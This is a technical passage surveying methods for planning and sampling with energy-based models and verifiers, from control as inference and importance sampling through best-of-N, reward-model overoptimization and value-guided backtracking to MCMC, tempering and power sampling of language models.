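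*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) keeps the Decision Transformer but relabels the recorded trajectories, using value estimates designed to stay stable when transitions are random. Like the earlier repair, this changes the target return given to the planner so that it reflects an action's average return.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

Levine corrects planning as inference by letting the planner change its policy but not the world:

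1. Consider only trajectory distributions that combine the true dynamics P with some policy π.
2. Choose the policy that brings this distribution closest, in KL divergence, to the tilted distribution q. The dynamics appear in both and cancel, which leaves the expected reward plus a bonus for keeping the policy random.
3. Solve for the policy backwards from the last step. Each action gets the value Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)], and the policy chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q/λ).

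With λ = 1, this policy takes the gamble once in 440,000 decisions. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) uses the same restriction to derive reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus.

The correction also matters when a system infers someone's goals from their behaviour. If its model assumes that people count on luck, it would infer from a refusal to gamble that the person doesn't want the prize. Dai and Du describe maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which avoids this by using the plain average.

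*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects to the framework itself, calling exponentiated reward a peculiar and arbitrary choice that became popular because it was convenient. Its method instead infers the probability that each action is optimal, accounting for the agent's uncertainty about the environment. That probability is also intractable, so the method approximates it.

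Levine's third step still requires E[V(s′)], an average that a score-only model cannot estimate by simulation. An agent gets samples of s′ by acting in the real world, but a planner that evaluates actions in advance needs another source of samples.

### Reweighting outcomes from another source

The planner can take outcomes s₁ to s_N from a log or another model and use the energy to correct their frequencies. If they come from a distribution with density b, then

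E[V(s′)] ≈ Σ w_i V(s_i) / Σ w_i, where w_i = exp(−E(s, a, s_i)) / b(s_i)

This is importance sampling. The sum of the weights takes the place of the unknown Z(s, a), so values for different actions become comparable. Suppose the other source produces wins and losses equally often. A win gets weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and a loss 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the weighted average of +10 and −10 is −8, the correct expected value. The weights must depend only on how likely an outcome is, because multiplying them by exp(V/λ) would bring back the optimism.

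Some training methods provide the weights directly. CTRL-SR, from *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025), trains a model to pick the true next state out of a set of decoys. If the decoys come from the log, the model learns how much more likely each state is after a given action than in the log as a whole. The weight for a logged state is then the exponential of the model's score, and computing it does not require knowing b.

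The correction works only if the other source covers the outcomes that matter. If that source contains no collisions, a courier taking the shortcut will seem to arrive on time in half of cases and late in the rest, no matter how accurate the energy is.

A planner can also try to draw outcomes from the energy itself. In *Offline Transition Modeling via Contrastive Energy Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2024) start from a candidate next state and repeatedly move it downhill in energy with added noise. They string the resulting states into simulated trajectories and average the returns. On a standard benchmark, this estimated the value of policies more accurately than earlier methods. The samples are approximate, and the average is meaningful only if the noise is included. Without it, the process moves toward the single most likely outcome, so a bet with a 90% chance of a small win and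 a 10% chance of ruin would look safe.

### Learning average values without drawing outcomes

A third approach uses the world model only to describe actions and lets real experience do the averaging. It relies on writing the dynamics as an inner product of two vectors, one for the situation and action and one for the outcome:

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

The average value of the next state is then

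E[V(s′)] = φ(s, a) · w, where w = ∫ μ(s′) V(s′) ds′

The integral still covers every possible outcome, but w is the same for all states and actions, so one can fit w to data instead of computing it. If the reward is also linear in φ, then the total value Q is too. Gao and colleagues show that this holds for every policy, with a different w for each.

For the gamble, let the features be the probabilities of winning, losing and receiving the safe payment. The gamble has features (0.1, 0.9, 0), the safe action has features (0, 0, 1), and w is (10, −10, 5). Their values are −8 and 5. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them has features (0.05, 0.45, 0.5), so we can compute its value, −1.5, even if nobody has tried it.

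An energy-based model doesn't start in this form, because its inner product is inside an exponential. Shribak, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Spectral Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, convert it as follows:

1. Define the energy as −f(s, a) · g(s′), where two neural networks produce the vectors f and g.
2. Rewrite exp(f · g) as exp(‖f‖²/2) · exp(−‖f − g‖²/2) · exp(‖g‖²/2). The middle factor is a Gaussian function of the distance between f and g.
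3. Approximate that factor with random frequencies ω. On average over ω, it equals cos(ω·f)cos(ω·g) + sin(ω·f)sin(ω·g). Let c(f) be the list of these cosines and sines for f. The middle factor is then approximately an inner product of c(f) and c(g).
4. Use the fact that probabilities add up to 1. This makes Z(s, a) linear in c(f) as well, apart from a factor that cancels, and the features become φ = c(f) / (c(f) · u) for some fixed vector u.

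In practice, people train an extra layer instead of computing u. Training f doesn't require Z either. Diff-SR, by Shribak and colleagues, adds noise to real next states and trains the networks to remove it. This estimates the gradient of the log density with respect to s′, from which Z(s, a) drops out because it doesn't depend on s′. CTRL-SR learns f from its decoys.

The agent then learns Q from recorded transitions, so the world model never has to produce an outcome. Each update moves Q(s, a) towards r + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the state that followed, a′ is the policy's next action, and γ discounts later rewards. Minimising the squared error brings Q to the average of these targets, so after repeated experience of the gamble, its Q value is −8.

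The conversion is exact only with infinitely many frequencies. The recorded transitions must cover the actions the policy will take, and the weights need refitting whenever the policy changes, though f can stay the same. The result is an average, so it doesn't show how widely the outcomes vary.

Shribak and colleagues tested Diff-SR on ten simulated control tasks. On HalfCheetah, a running task, it reached a return of 7,224 after 200,000 steps, compared with 2,564 for PolyGRAD, which draws trajectories from a diffusion world model. Diff-SR also ran about four times as fast as PolyGRAD. On a humanoid task, it reached 821, compared with 1,027 for PolyGRAD and 1,794 for SAC, a standard method that doesn't use a world model.

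Gao and colleagues compared several kinds of features on 27 control tasks, and the two energy-based methods, Diff-SR and CTRL-SR, did best. On eight tasks with camera images, both performed about as well as leading planners and simulators and trained much faster. The features lose some information, however. In theory, f should already contain everything Q needs, but when the researchers let errors in Q adjust f as well, performance improved on every task they tried. *Efficient Diffusion Policy Fine Tuning with Latent Noise Representation Bridging* (2026) has since used Diff-SR features to fine-tune robot policies that generate actions by removing noise.

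These experiments are good evidence that the features make learning efficient, but they hardly test the averaging. Most of the tasks use the MuJoCo physics simulator, whose locomotion tasks Paster and colleagues class as deterministic or nearly so. An agent that counted on luck would lose little in such tasks. Support for using these methods in a random world therefore comes mainly from the derivation. Tasks with random outcomes, such as 2048, would be a better test.

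## Combining a verifier with a model that can propose

A score-only model is much easier to use when another model can supply candidates. Suppose the courier company has a language model that drafts the day's schedule and a program that checks each draft against the rules on driving hours and deadlines. The language model is the reference model and the program is the verifier. The target is again the tilted distribution, with reward r and temperature λ. This target does not lead to plans that rely on good luck here, because the company controls everything in its schedule.

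### Rejection sampling and best-of-N

Rejection sampling draws from the tilted distribution exactly. If no reward exceeds r_max, the procedure is:

1. Draw a draft from the reference model.
2. Keep it with probability exp((r − r_max)/λ).
3. Otherwise, discard it and start again.

With a pass-or-fail verifier and λ near zero, this means drafting until something passes. This gives an exact sample from the reference model's passing drafts without requiring Z. The average number of drafts is one over the pass rate, so a pass rate of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000 drafts. Graded rewards can require far more drafts. If the rewards range from 0 to 1, the average can approach exp(1/λ), which is 22,000 drafts at λ = 0.1 and 485 million at λ = 0.05.

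In practice, a team will set a limit of C drafts. If each draft passes with probability p, all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^C, which is at most exp(−Cp). *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) uses this bound for a sampler that accepts or rejects one token at a time. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, no draft passes 37% of the time with a limit of 10,000 drafts, and about 1% of the time with a limit of 46,000. The limit doesn't bias the drafts that pass.

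Best-of-N has a fixed cost. It draws N drafts and returns the one with the highest score. Let F(y) be the probability that a draft from the reference model scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. If all scores differ, best-of-N returns y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

because every draft must score no higher than y, and at least one must equal it. For example, if half of all drafts are poor, 40% are fair and 10% are good, best-of-4 returns a poor draft 6% of the time, a fair one 59% and a good one 34%. Best-of-16 returns a good one 81% of the time.

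The KL divergence of best-of-N from the reference model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.84 nats at N = 16 and 8.2 nats at N = 10,000. Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. For example, if the reference model has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when each possible output is so improbable that the N drafts almost never repeat, as with long texts.

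The same distribution gives a limit that is easier to use for safety. Best-of-N makes no draft more than N times as likely as it was under the reference model. If one in a million of the reference model's drafts is dangerous, best-of-16 returns a dangerous one at most 16 times in a million, however wrong the verifier's scores are. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top-scoring fraction of drafts, rely on a similar limit.

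### Coverage decides the cost

Neither method can return a draft that the reference model never proposes. The number of drafts both methods need therefore depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the reference model assigns to drafts that are likely under the target distribution. Rejection sampling needs a number of drafts equal to the largest ratio between a draft's target probability and its reference probability. For a pass-or-fail verifier, this ratio is one over the pass rate, and best-of-N needs an N of about that size to have a good chance of including a passing draft.

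A better reference model improves coverage, which a more accurate verifier cannot do. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as fitting the model directly to the tilted distribution, which moves the computation from every use to a single training run.

Poor coverage also makes the verifier's errors more harmful. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it by a coefficient C, the ratio of target to reference probability, averaged over drafts from the target. A large C means poor coverage. Let ε be the verifier's root-mean-square error on drafts from the reference model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing a draft, there are cases in which its expected true reward falls short of the target's by at least

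¼ · ε · √C

If the error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 10,000, the shortfall is a quarter of the scale.

The bound is this severe because a small average error can come from large errors on rare drafts. Suppose the verifier is perfect except that it gives full marks to one worthless draft, which turns up once in 10,000. Its root-mean-square error is then 0.01. A test on 500 random drafts would miss the flaw 95% of the time, but best-of-10,000 sampling would include the worthless draft 63% of the time.

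### How more drafts can make the answer worse

With a pass-or-fail verifier, generating more drafts doesn't lower the quality of those that pass, but mistaken passes limit that quality. If one draft in 10,000 is good and the verifier also passes one bad draft in 10,000, about half of all passing drafts are bad. The verifier therefore has to pass bad drafts at a far lower rate than the model produces good ones, which is hard when good drafts are rare.

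The problem is worse with graded verifiers, because sampling more drafts can lower the quality of the one selected. Suppose a draft's true quality equals its percentile in the verifier's ranking, except that the top 5% are worthless. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of N drafts, the average true quality of its pick is 0.45 at N = 1, 0.62 at N = 4, 0.39 at N = 16 and 0.07 at N = 50, even though the pick's average verifier score keeps rising. Similarly, a planner that searches a flawed world model for too long passes over working plans for bad ones that the model overrates.

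The first careful measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments and used these as verifiers. Under best-of-N, the true score followed

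R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and α and β depend on the verifier. The true score peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. The team chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to N = 60,000.

Larger verifiers and more training data raised the peak true score, though verifiers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning against the same verifiers needed much more KL divergence to achieve the same gain, but it reached a higher peak. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised.

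Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, provide one. In their model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards, K the allowed KL divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the verifier, and p the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Allowing more divergence helps only until K reaches roughly log(pM). Since K is about log N for best-of-N, the useful number of drafts grows as a power of the number of comparisons.

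The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth, verifiers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest verifier, log M without the square root fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992), so the slow growth is better established than its exact form. Because the growth is slow, collecting more comparisons soon brings little extra protection.

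### Corrections for an imperfect verifier

The simplest correction is to stop at the right N. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, a method that uses a set of drafts with both verifier scores and true scores to find the N at which the average true score stops rising. A theorem in the paper supports this method by showing that, as N grows, the true score either always moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once.

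The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it can't hold that generally. Suppose the good drafts are those in the bottom fifth of the verifier's ranking and those between the 90th and 99th percentiles. The chance that best-of-N returns a good draft is 29% at N = 1, drops to 21% at N = 2, climbs to 71% at N = 25, and then falls towards zero. A team should therefore plot the true score over the whole range of N it might use, rather than stop where the curve first changes direction.

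Khalaf and colleagues also tune soft best-of-N, which picks among the N drafts with probability proportional to exp(r/λ) rather than always taking the top one. In one test, the verifier ranked the top 5% of 60,000 drafts in reverse and was right about the rest. From about N = 50, tuned soft best-of-N earned around 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Another variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of drafts and keeps the best. When rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of the tilted distribution with the same average reward. All these methods need some true scores for calibration. Collecting them may be costly but only has to be done once.

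Huang and colleagues change the target distribution instead. Best-of-N relies on N both to find good drafts and to limit exploitation, so its worst-case shortfall has two parts. One shrinks roughly as C/N, and the other grows as ε√N. Even with the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3), when a better method could achieve order ε. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two jobs by giving each draft the weight

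w(y) = max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

where β sets the degree of caution and the cut-off c makes the weights average 1. It then applies rejection sampling with these weights. For four drafts with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 and a β of 0.2, the cut-off is 0.4 and the weights are 0, 0, 1 and 3. The top draft therefore wins 75% of the time.

These weights grow in proportion to the score, not exponentially, so rejection sampling needs on the order of 1/β drafts. Once β is set, the guaranteed performance doesn't fall as N grows. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the reference model, Phi-3-Mini, with a budget of 8,192 drafts per question. The first number is for best-of-N and the second is for InferenceTimePessimism.

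| Verifier | School maths (GSM8K) | Maths and chemistry (MMLU) | Advanced maths (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B parameters | −5.6 / 0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | 3.3 / 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM, 2B | 4.1 / 5.6 | 7.6 / 14.3 | 15.4 / 18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | 12.1 / 12.0 | 25.4 / 24.5 | 41.7 / 41.5 |
| Armo-RM, 7B | 13.1 / 12.4 | 16.2 / 21.1 | 21.7 / 26.7 |

The new method improves most clearly on best-of-N with the weakest verifier on school maths, where best-of-N makes the model worse. Many of the other differences are within the margin of error, which is about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other tasks. The comparison also favours the new method, since the researchers tuned β but left N at 8,192. Choosing a better verifier mattered more than choosing between the two methods.

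### Grading one step at a time

When complete drafts rarely pass, a process verifier can help by grading partial ones. The ideal score for a partial draft is its value V, the average of exp(r/λ) over all the ways in which the reference model might complete it. With a pass-or-fail verifier, V is the probability that the completed draft will pass. If V is exact, one can choose each step with probability proportional to

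π(step | draft so far) · V(draft with that step)

where π is the reference model, and the finished drafts follow the tilted distribution exactly.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. The reference model writes strings of a, b and c, choosing each with equal probability at every step, and c is forbidden. For 100 symbols, only one string in 4 × 10^17 passes, so rejection sampling of whole strings is impractical. With exact values, the sampler can reject a bad symbol as soon as it appears. Each symbol then takes 1.5 tries on average, so the whole string takes 150. The reference model now needs good coverage only at each step rather than over the whole string.

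Now suppose the process verifier overrates every partial string that ends in *a* by 10%. Step-by-step sampling then picks *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of the correct 50%. This error is small at each step but accumulates as the string grows.

| Length | Correct number of a's | Number produced | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 ± 5 | 52 ± 5 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 500 ± 16 | 524 ± 16 | 0.55 |
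| 10,000 | 5,000 ± 50 | 5,238 ± 50 | 0.98 |

At 10,000 symbols, the sampler produces almost entirely different strings from the ones it should. None of them contains a c, so checking the finished strings would not reveal the error. The error is harmless if any valid string will do, but it would ruin an estimate of how often something happens.

Delayed scores can be worse. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, strings from the target distribution average 73% ones, while those from the reference model average 50%. If each score reflects the string as it was one step earlier, it doesn't help choose the next symbol, so step-by-step sampling reproduces the reference model's distribution.

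Errors don't accumulate like this when the process verifier is consistent, meaning that its values are exact for some final score, even if that score is slightly wrong. Each partial draft's value then equals the average value of its extensions under the reference model, which an engineer can test without knowing the true values. The three-symbol example fails this test because a partial string ending in b has a value of 1 (in suitable units), while its extensions average 1.05. Some ways of building a verifier guarantee consistency, though such verifiers may be harder to train. Ordinary training on sampled completions doesn't guarantee it.

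### A random walk that erases steps

Sampling by counting, as in the depot example, has the same weakness, because errors in approximate counts can multiply. Sinclair and Jerrum's 1989 random walk overcomes this by sometimes backtracking. Rohatgi and colleagues' method, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), extends the walk from uniform sampling of valid solutions to any reference model and any nonnegative weighting of complete drafts.

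VGB starts from an empty draft and repeats these steps, where V is the process verifier's estimate:

1. Give each possible next symbol the weight π(symbol | draft) · V(draft with that symbol).
2. Give the option of erasing the last symbol the weight V(draft).
3. Choose one of these options with probability proportional to its weight.

Once a draft is complete, the walk can only erase. In the version used in the proofs, the walk also stays put half the time, which ensures that it converges.

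In the three-symbol example, VGB still adds *a* more often than *b*, in the ratio 1.1 to 1. But the same error also makes VGB more likely to erase *a*. It erases the last symbol 51.2% of the time if that symbol is *a* and 48.8% if it is *b*. Delayed scores also become useful, because VGB can erase the previous symbol if they show it was a mistake.

If all the weights at each draft are multiplied by the reference model's probability of that draft, the weight for adding a symbol equals the weight for erasing it. In the long run, such a walk spends time at each draft in proportion to the sum of its multiplied weights. A complete draft has only one weight, which is its reference probability times its final score. So if the final score is exact, VGB visits complete drafts in exactly the proportions of the tilted distribution, however large the errors in the intermediate scores.

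The intermediate scores affect only how long this takes. Suppose drafts have H steps and every estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε_V of the true value. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that after about H²(1 + ε_V)⁴ moves, up to logarithmic factors, the distribution of complete drafts is within any chosen total variation distance of the target. The walk is at a complete draft with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε_V)H), so getting one may take on the order of H runs, or about H³ moves in total. Making the walk stay longer at complete drafts reduces the total to about H².

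That still takes a lot of computation. With accurate values, VGB erases a symbol on half of its moves, so it takes about 10,000 moves to first complete a string of 100 symbols. Each move may need several calls to the reference model and the verifier. Treating a sentence or a subtask as one step would help by making H smaller.

### What VGB requires of the verifier

The assumption about errors concerns ratios, which are hardest to estimate accurately where success is unlikely. After one allowed symbol in the 100-symbol example, the true value is about 4 × 10^−18. No feasible number of sampled completions would include a success, so a verifier trained on them could easily learn a value of zero. Standard training also minimises squared error, which is insensitive to ratios between small numbers. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a bound on additive error isn't enough for any efficient algorithm.

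Under a relaxed requirement, the ratios between estimated and true values need only be close to 1 on average over drafts from the target, and the final score needn't be exact. But the guarantee is then much weaker. With H = 100 and ε_V = 0.1, it ensures only that at least 90% of the target's drafts are no more than about 58,000 times less likely than they should be. This allows a later best-of-N search to find good drafts, but it's useless for estimating frequencies.

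In their experiments, VGB mostly produced more accurate distributions than step-by-step sampling:

- With a trained verifier in the three-symbol task, its KL divergence from the target was lower, and the advantage grew with length.
- In a task where a language model had to complete sequences of brackets, it gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than versions of best-of-N and rejection sampling that work block by block, with a similar number of calls to the model.
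- When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, the error in the distribution of lengths was 70 for VGB and 92 for step-by-step sampling, a gap of about two standard errors. Their variety and the types of objects they used were about equally accurate.
- In 32-token sentences without the letter e, VGB's text was more coherent, according to another language model. This test used a simple formula instead of a trained process verifier.

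The implementation stops as soon as it completes a draft, which saves time but loses the exact guarantee. In the three-symbol example with a 10% error, stopping there would leave a total variation distance of only about 0.015 at any length, so it seems reasonable when the scores are fairly accurate. It is less certain whether VGB works at scale, because the language-model tests used small models and short texts.

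Later work has extended the method. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) lets the walk fill in and erase positions in any order, so it can also start from a finished draft and repair it. *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB belongs to a broader class of random walks that can return to earlier states. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) relates VGB to sequential Monte Carlo, which develops many partial drafts in parallel.

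### When to search and when to sample

Search is the better choice when the verifier is reliable and one good answer is enough. The courier company needs one schedule that obeys the rules, and it doesn't matter how often the reference model would have written it. Best-of-N is simple, runs in parallel, and performed about as well as the more careful method in many of the tests by Huang and colleagues. They suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, a case in which best-of-N is nearly optimal according to their theory. They expect a larger difference between the methods in tasks such as grading whole proofs.

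Sampling is necessary when the proportions matter, for example if the company wants to know what share of valid schedules would overload a driver. Rejection sampling is the best method if enough drafts pass. If too few pass, VGB is an option when there is a good process verifier. Best-of-N would overrepresent the drafts the verifier rates highest.

Sampling can also find the best answer more reliably when a process verifier guides the choice of steps. Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 5, while another leads to 10 1% of the time and to 0 otherwise. At λ = 2, their values are 12.2 and 2.5, so a search that keeps only the highest-rated opening never finds the 10. If the reference model proposes both openings equally often, a sampler reaches the 10 in about 10% of runs, so 20 runs have an 88% chance of finding it at least once. Rohatgi and colleagues give a formal example of this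 effect, and cite experiments by Puri and colleagues in which sampling worked better with imperfect process verifiers.

But sampling exactly from the tilted distribution doesn't protect against a bad verifier if the temperature is too low. Suppose every sound schedule scores 0.5, and one draft in a million is an unsound schedule that scores 1. At λ = 0.03, the tilted distribution gives the unsound schedule a probability of 95%. Best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a million, because it is rarely among the 16 drafts.

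## Drawing approximate samples from a score

Rejection sampling, best-of-N and VGB need a reference model that can propose candidates. A planner with only an energy function can still draw approximate samples. The table lists the usual methods, roughly in the order an engineer would try them.

| Method | Needs | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Energy values and a proposal distribution with a known density | A few draws get nearly all the weight |
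| Metropolis–Hastings | Energy values and a way to propose changes | Moves slowly and stays in one mode |
| Langevin dynamics | Gradients of the energy | Stays in one mode; large steps cause bias |
| Parallel tempering | Several chains at different temperatures | Hot chains miss narrow modes |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | A sequence of easier targets, such as scores for partial outcomes | All survivors share one ancestor |
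| Trained sampler | Many energy evaluations, usually with gradients | Drops modes |

### Importance sampling and Metropolis–Hastings

As with logged outcomes, importance sampling gives each draw the weight w = exp(−E(x))/b(x), where b is the density of the proposal distribution. To get samples instead of weighted averages, one picks from the draws with probability proportional to their weights. The effective sample size (ESS),

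ESS = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as informative. A hundred equal weights give an ESS of 100, and a single dominant weight gives an ESS of about 1.

Small mismatches between the proposal and the target multiply across dimensions. Suppose both are Gaussians with the same spread, but the proposal's mean is off by half a standard deviation in every dimension. As the number of draws grows, the ESS approaches 78% of that number in one dimension and 8% in ten. In 50 dimensions, the size of a Push-T plan, it approaches one effective sample per 270,000 draws.

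Metropolis–Hastings avoids the need for a good overall proposal by changing one outcome step by step. From the current outcome x, it repeats:

1. Propose a new outcome x′ from a distribution q(x′ | x).
2. Accept it with probability min(1, exp(E(x) − E(x′)) · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x)).
3. Otherwise, stay at x and count it again.

The rule uses only the ratio of two probabilities, so the partition function Z cancels. On the courier's shortcut, the weights are 40 for on time, 40 for late and 20 for a collision. Each proposal picks one of the other two outcomes at random. From "on time", the chain accepts a proposed collision half the time, and from "collision", it always accepts "on time". If the chain spends 40% of its time at "on time" and 20% at "collision", then 40% × ½ × ½ = 10% of its steps go from "on time" to "collision" and 20% × ½ = 10% go back, so these proportions stay the same. The chain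 must stay on one route because Z differs between routes and would not cancel.

Metropolis–Hastings works for text, schedules and anything else the model can score. One variant, Gibbs sampling, redraws a single variable from its exact conditional distribution and accepts every proposal. Metropolis–Hastings samples are correlated, however. The chain accepts small proposed changes but barely moves, and it rejects most large ones.

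### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics uses the gradient to choose better changes:

x ← x − η∇E(x) + √(2η) · ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is fresh Gaussian noise.

The samples are exact only as η approaches zero. For the energy x²/2, whose correct variance is 1, a step size of 0.5 gives a variance of 1.33. This makes values above 4 about eight times too frequent, which would badly distort an estimate of a rare event. The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes this bias by treating each step as a Metropolis–Hastings proposal. Dai and Du note that many methods for training energy models skip the correction and run a fixed number of steps.

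Hamiltonian Monte Carlo travels further between samples. It gives x a random momentum v and repeats the following update L times, with step size ε:

v ← v − (ε/2)∇E(x), x ← x + εv, v ← v − (ε/2)∇E(x)

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo then accepts the end point with probability min(1, exp(H − H′)), where H = E(x) + ‖v‖²/2 at the start and H′ is the same quantity at the end. The samples are much less correlated, but each one requires gradients for L steps. Like Langevin dynamics, the method needs continuous outcomes and a differentiable energy.

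### How a chain gets trapped

Suppose an energy function scores whole days of city traffic. Days with the bridge open and days with it closed are equally probable, but an in-between day, with half the traffic diverted, has an energy 10 higher than either. The courier has a collision on 1% of open days and 9% of closed days, so the true collision risk is 5%.

A chain that changes the traffic a little at a time has to pass through days with in-between traffic, which means climbing by 10 in energy. At temperature 1, it accepts that climb with probability e⁻¹⁰, or about once in 22,000 tries. At temperature 5, which divides every energy by 5, the probability is e⁻², or about once in 7 tries.

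If the chain starts on an open day and tries to climb 2,000 times, there is a 91% chance that it never leaves the open days. If it stays there and produces the equivalent of 10,000 independent days, the estimated risk is 1%, with a standard error of 0.1%.

The chain's record looks normal because the checks only compare open days with other open days. The chain accepts a healthy share of proposals, its first half agrees with its second, and its energies are typical because both kinds of day have similar energies. Three more chains from the same starting day would probably agree with it too, since all four stay among open days 70% of the time.

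An engineer who knows about the bridge can add a proposal that switches directly between open and closed days. It is harder to reach a mode that nobody knows about. Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) point out in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with Diffusion Paths* that separate modes are common in Bayesian posteriors, and that Langevin and Hamiltonian methods rarely cross between them because they too make local moves.

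### Tempering and annealing

Parallel tempering runs one chain at temperature 1 and others at higher temperatures, and lets neighbours exchange outcomes. Chains i and j swap with probability

min(1, exp[(1/T_i − 1/T_j) · (E(x_i) − E(x_j))])

The hot chains cross barriers easily, and swaps move the states they reach to the cold chain, the only one whose samples are used. A proposed swap always happens if the hotter chain has the lower energy. If the cold chain has energy 3 at temperature 1 and its neighbour has energy 5 at temperature 2, a proposed swap happens 37% of the time. Chains whose temperatures are too far apart seldom swap.

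The method works poorly when modes differ in width. For example, if two Gaussian modes in ten dimensions are equally probable but one is half as wide as the other, the narrow mode's share falls from one half to 1 in 257 at temperature 5. In 50 dimensions, it falls to about one in a trillion, so the hot chain almost never reaches the narrow mode. According to Chen and colleagues, the resulting slowdown grows exponentially with dimension for any choice of temperatures.

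One alternative to tempering adds noise to the outcomes instead of raising the temperature. The noise blurs the modes together but preserves each mode's share of the probability. The method adds noise to the current outcome, removes it with a learned model, and uses Metropolis–Hastings to accept or reject the whole path. A poor learned model leads to more rejections, but the method still targets the exact cold distribution. On several Bayesian posteriors, it estimated the weights of the modes better than tempering did. It requires the gradient of the log density at every noise level, which must first be learned from the energy.

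Annealing, a simpler method, starts a chain at a high temperature and gradually cools it. This works well for finding low-energy outcomes but not for estimating their frequencies. Once a chain is too cold to cross the barriers between modes, it stays in its current mode, so the share of runs in each mode reflects the temperature at which they got stuck, not the final temperature. Annealed importance sampling corrects these shares by weighting the runs, and the weights also give an estimate of Z.

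### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo develops many candidates at once and discards weak ones along the way. To write texts or schedules that a verifier will rate highly, it keeps N partial drafts and repeats:

1. Extend each draft by one token from the reference model.
2. Give it the weight ψ(new draft)/ψ(old draft).
3. Draw N drafts from this set with replacement, in proportion to their weights.

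The twist function ψ plays the role of a process verifier's value. If three drafts each have a ψ of 0.2 and their extensions have ψ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the weights are 0.5, 1 and 3, and the third draft gets two-thirds of the copies on average. The last step uses the true final score instead of ψ, so the effect of errors in the twist function disappears as N grows.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao et al., 2024) shows how to learn ψ when only complete texts can be scored. Its contrastive training raises ψ for the beginnings of texts that fit the target and lowers it for the beginnings that the current sampler produces. For an energy over complete outcomes, the stages of sequential Monte Carlo can be successively lower temperatures, with a few Metropolis–Hastings moves at each.

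With a finite N, the method may discard a draft that starts badly but would have ended well. Repeated copying also reduces variety. After a hundred rounds, a thousand drafts may all share the same opening, so they provide only one sample of the first decision.

### Power sampling of language models

A language model can generate text from its own distribution p, but not from the power distribution, which is proportional to p(x)^α for some α above 1. Raising p to this power favours texts whose overall probability is high. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses Metropolis–Hastings to sample from the power distribution, on the theory that likely chains of reasoning are more often correct.

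Lowering the temperature of each next-token choice is different from sampling from the power distribution. Suppose a model writes "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. With α = 4, the power distribution gives "ab" a weight of 0.4⁴ = 0.0256 and the other two a combined weight of 2 × 0.3⁴ = 0.0162, so "ab" is sampled 61% of the time. Low-temperature decoding chooses the first token by comparing 0.4⁴ with 0.6⁴, so it starts with "a" only 16% of the time. It adds the probabilities of "ba" and "bb" before raising them to the fourth power, which favors openings with many mediocre continuations.

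Karan and Du's sampler generates text in blocks of 192 tokens, up to 3,072 tokens. After adding a block, it performs ten Metropolis–Hastings steps. Each step picks a random position in the text so far, rewrites everything after it at low temperature, and accepts or rejects the result. The table gives the accuracy of a single answer. GRPO is a standard reinforcement learning method, here applied to maths problems.

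| Model and task | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
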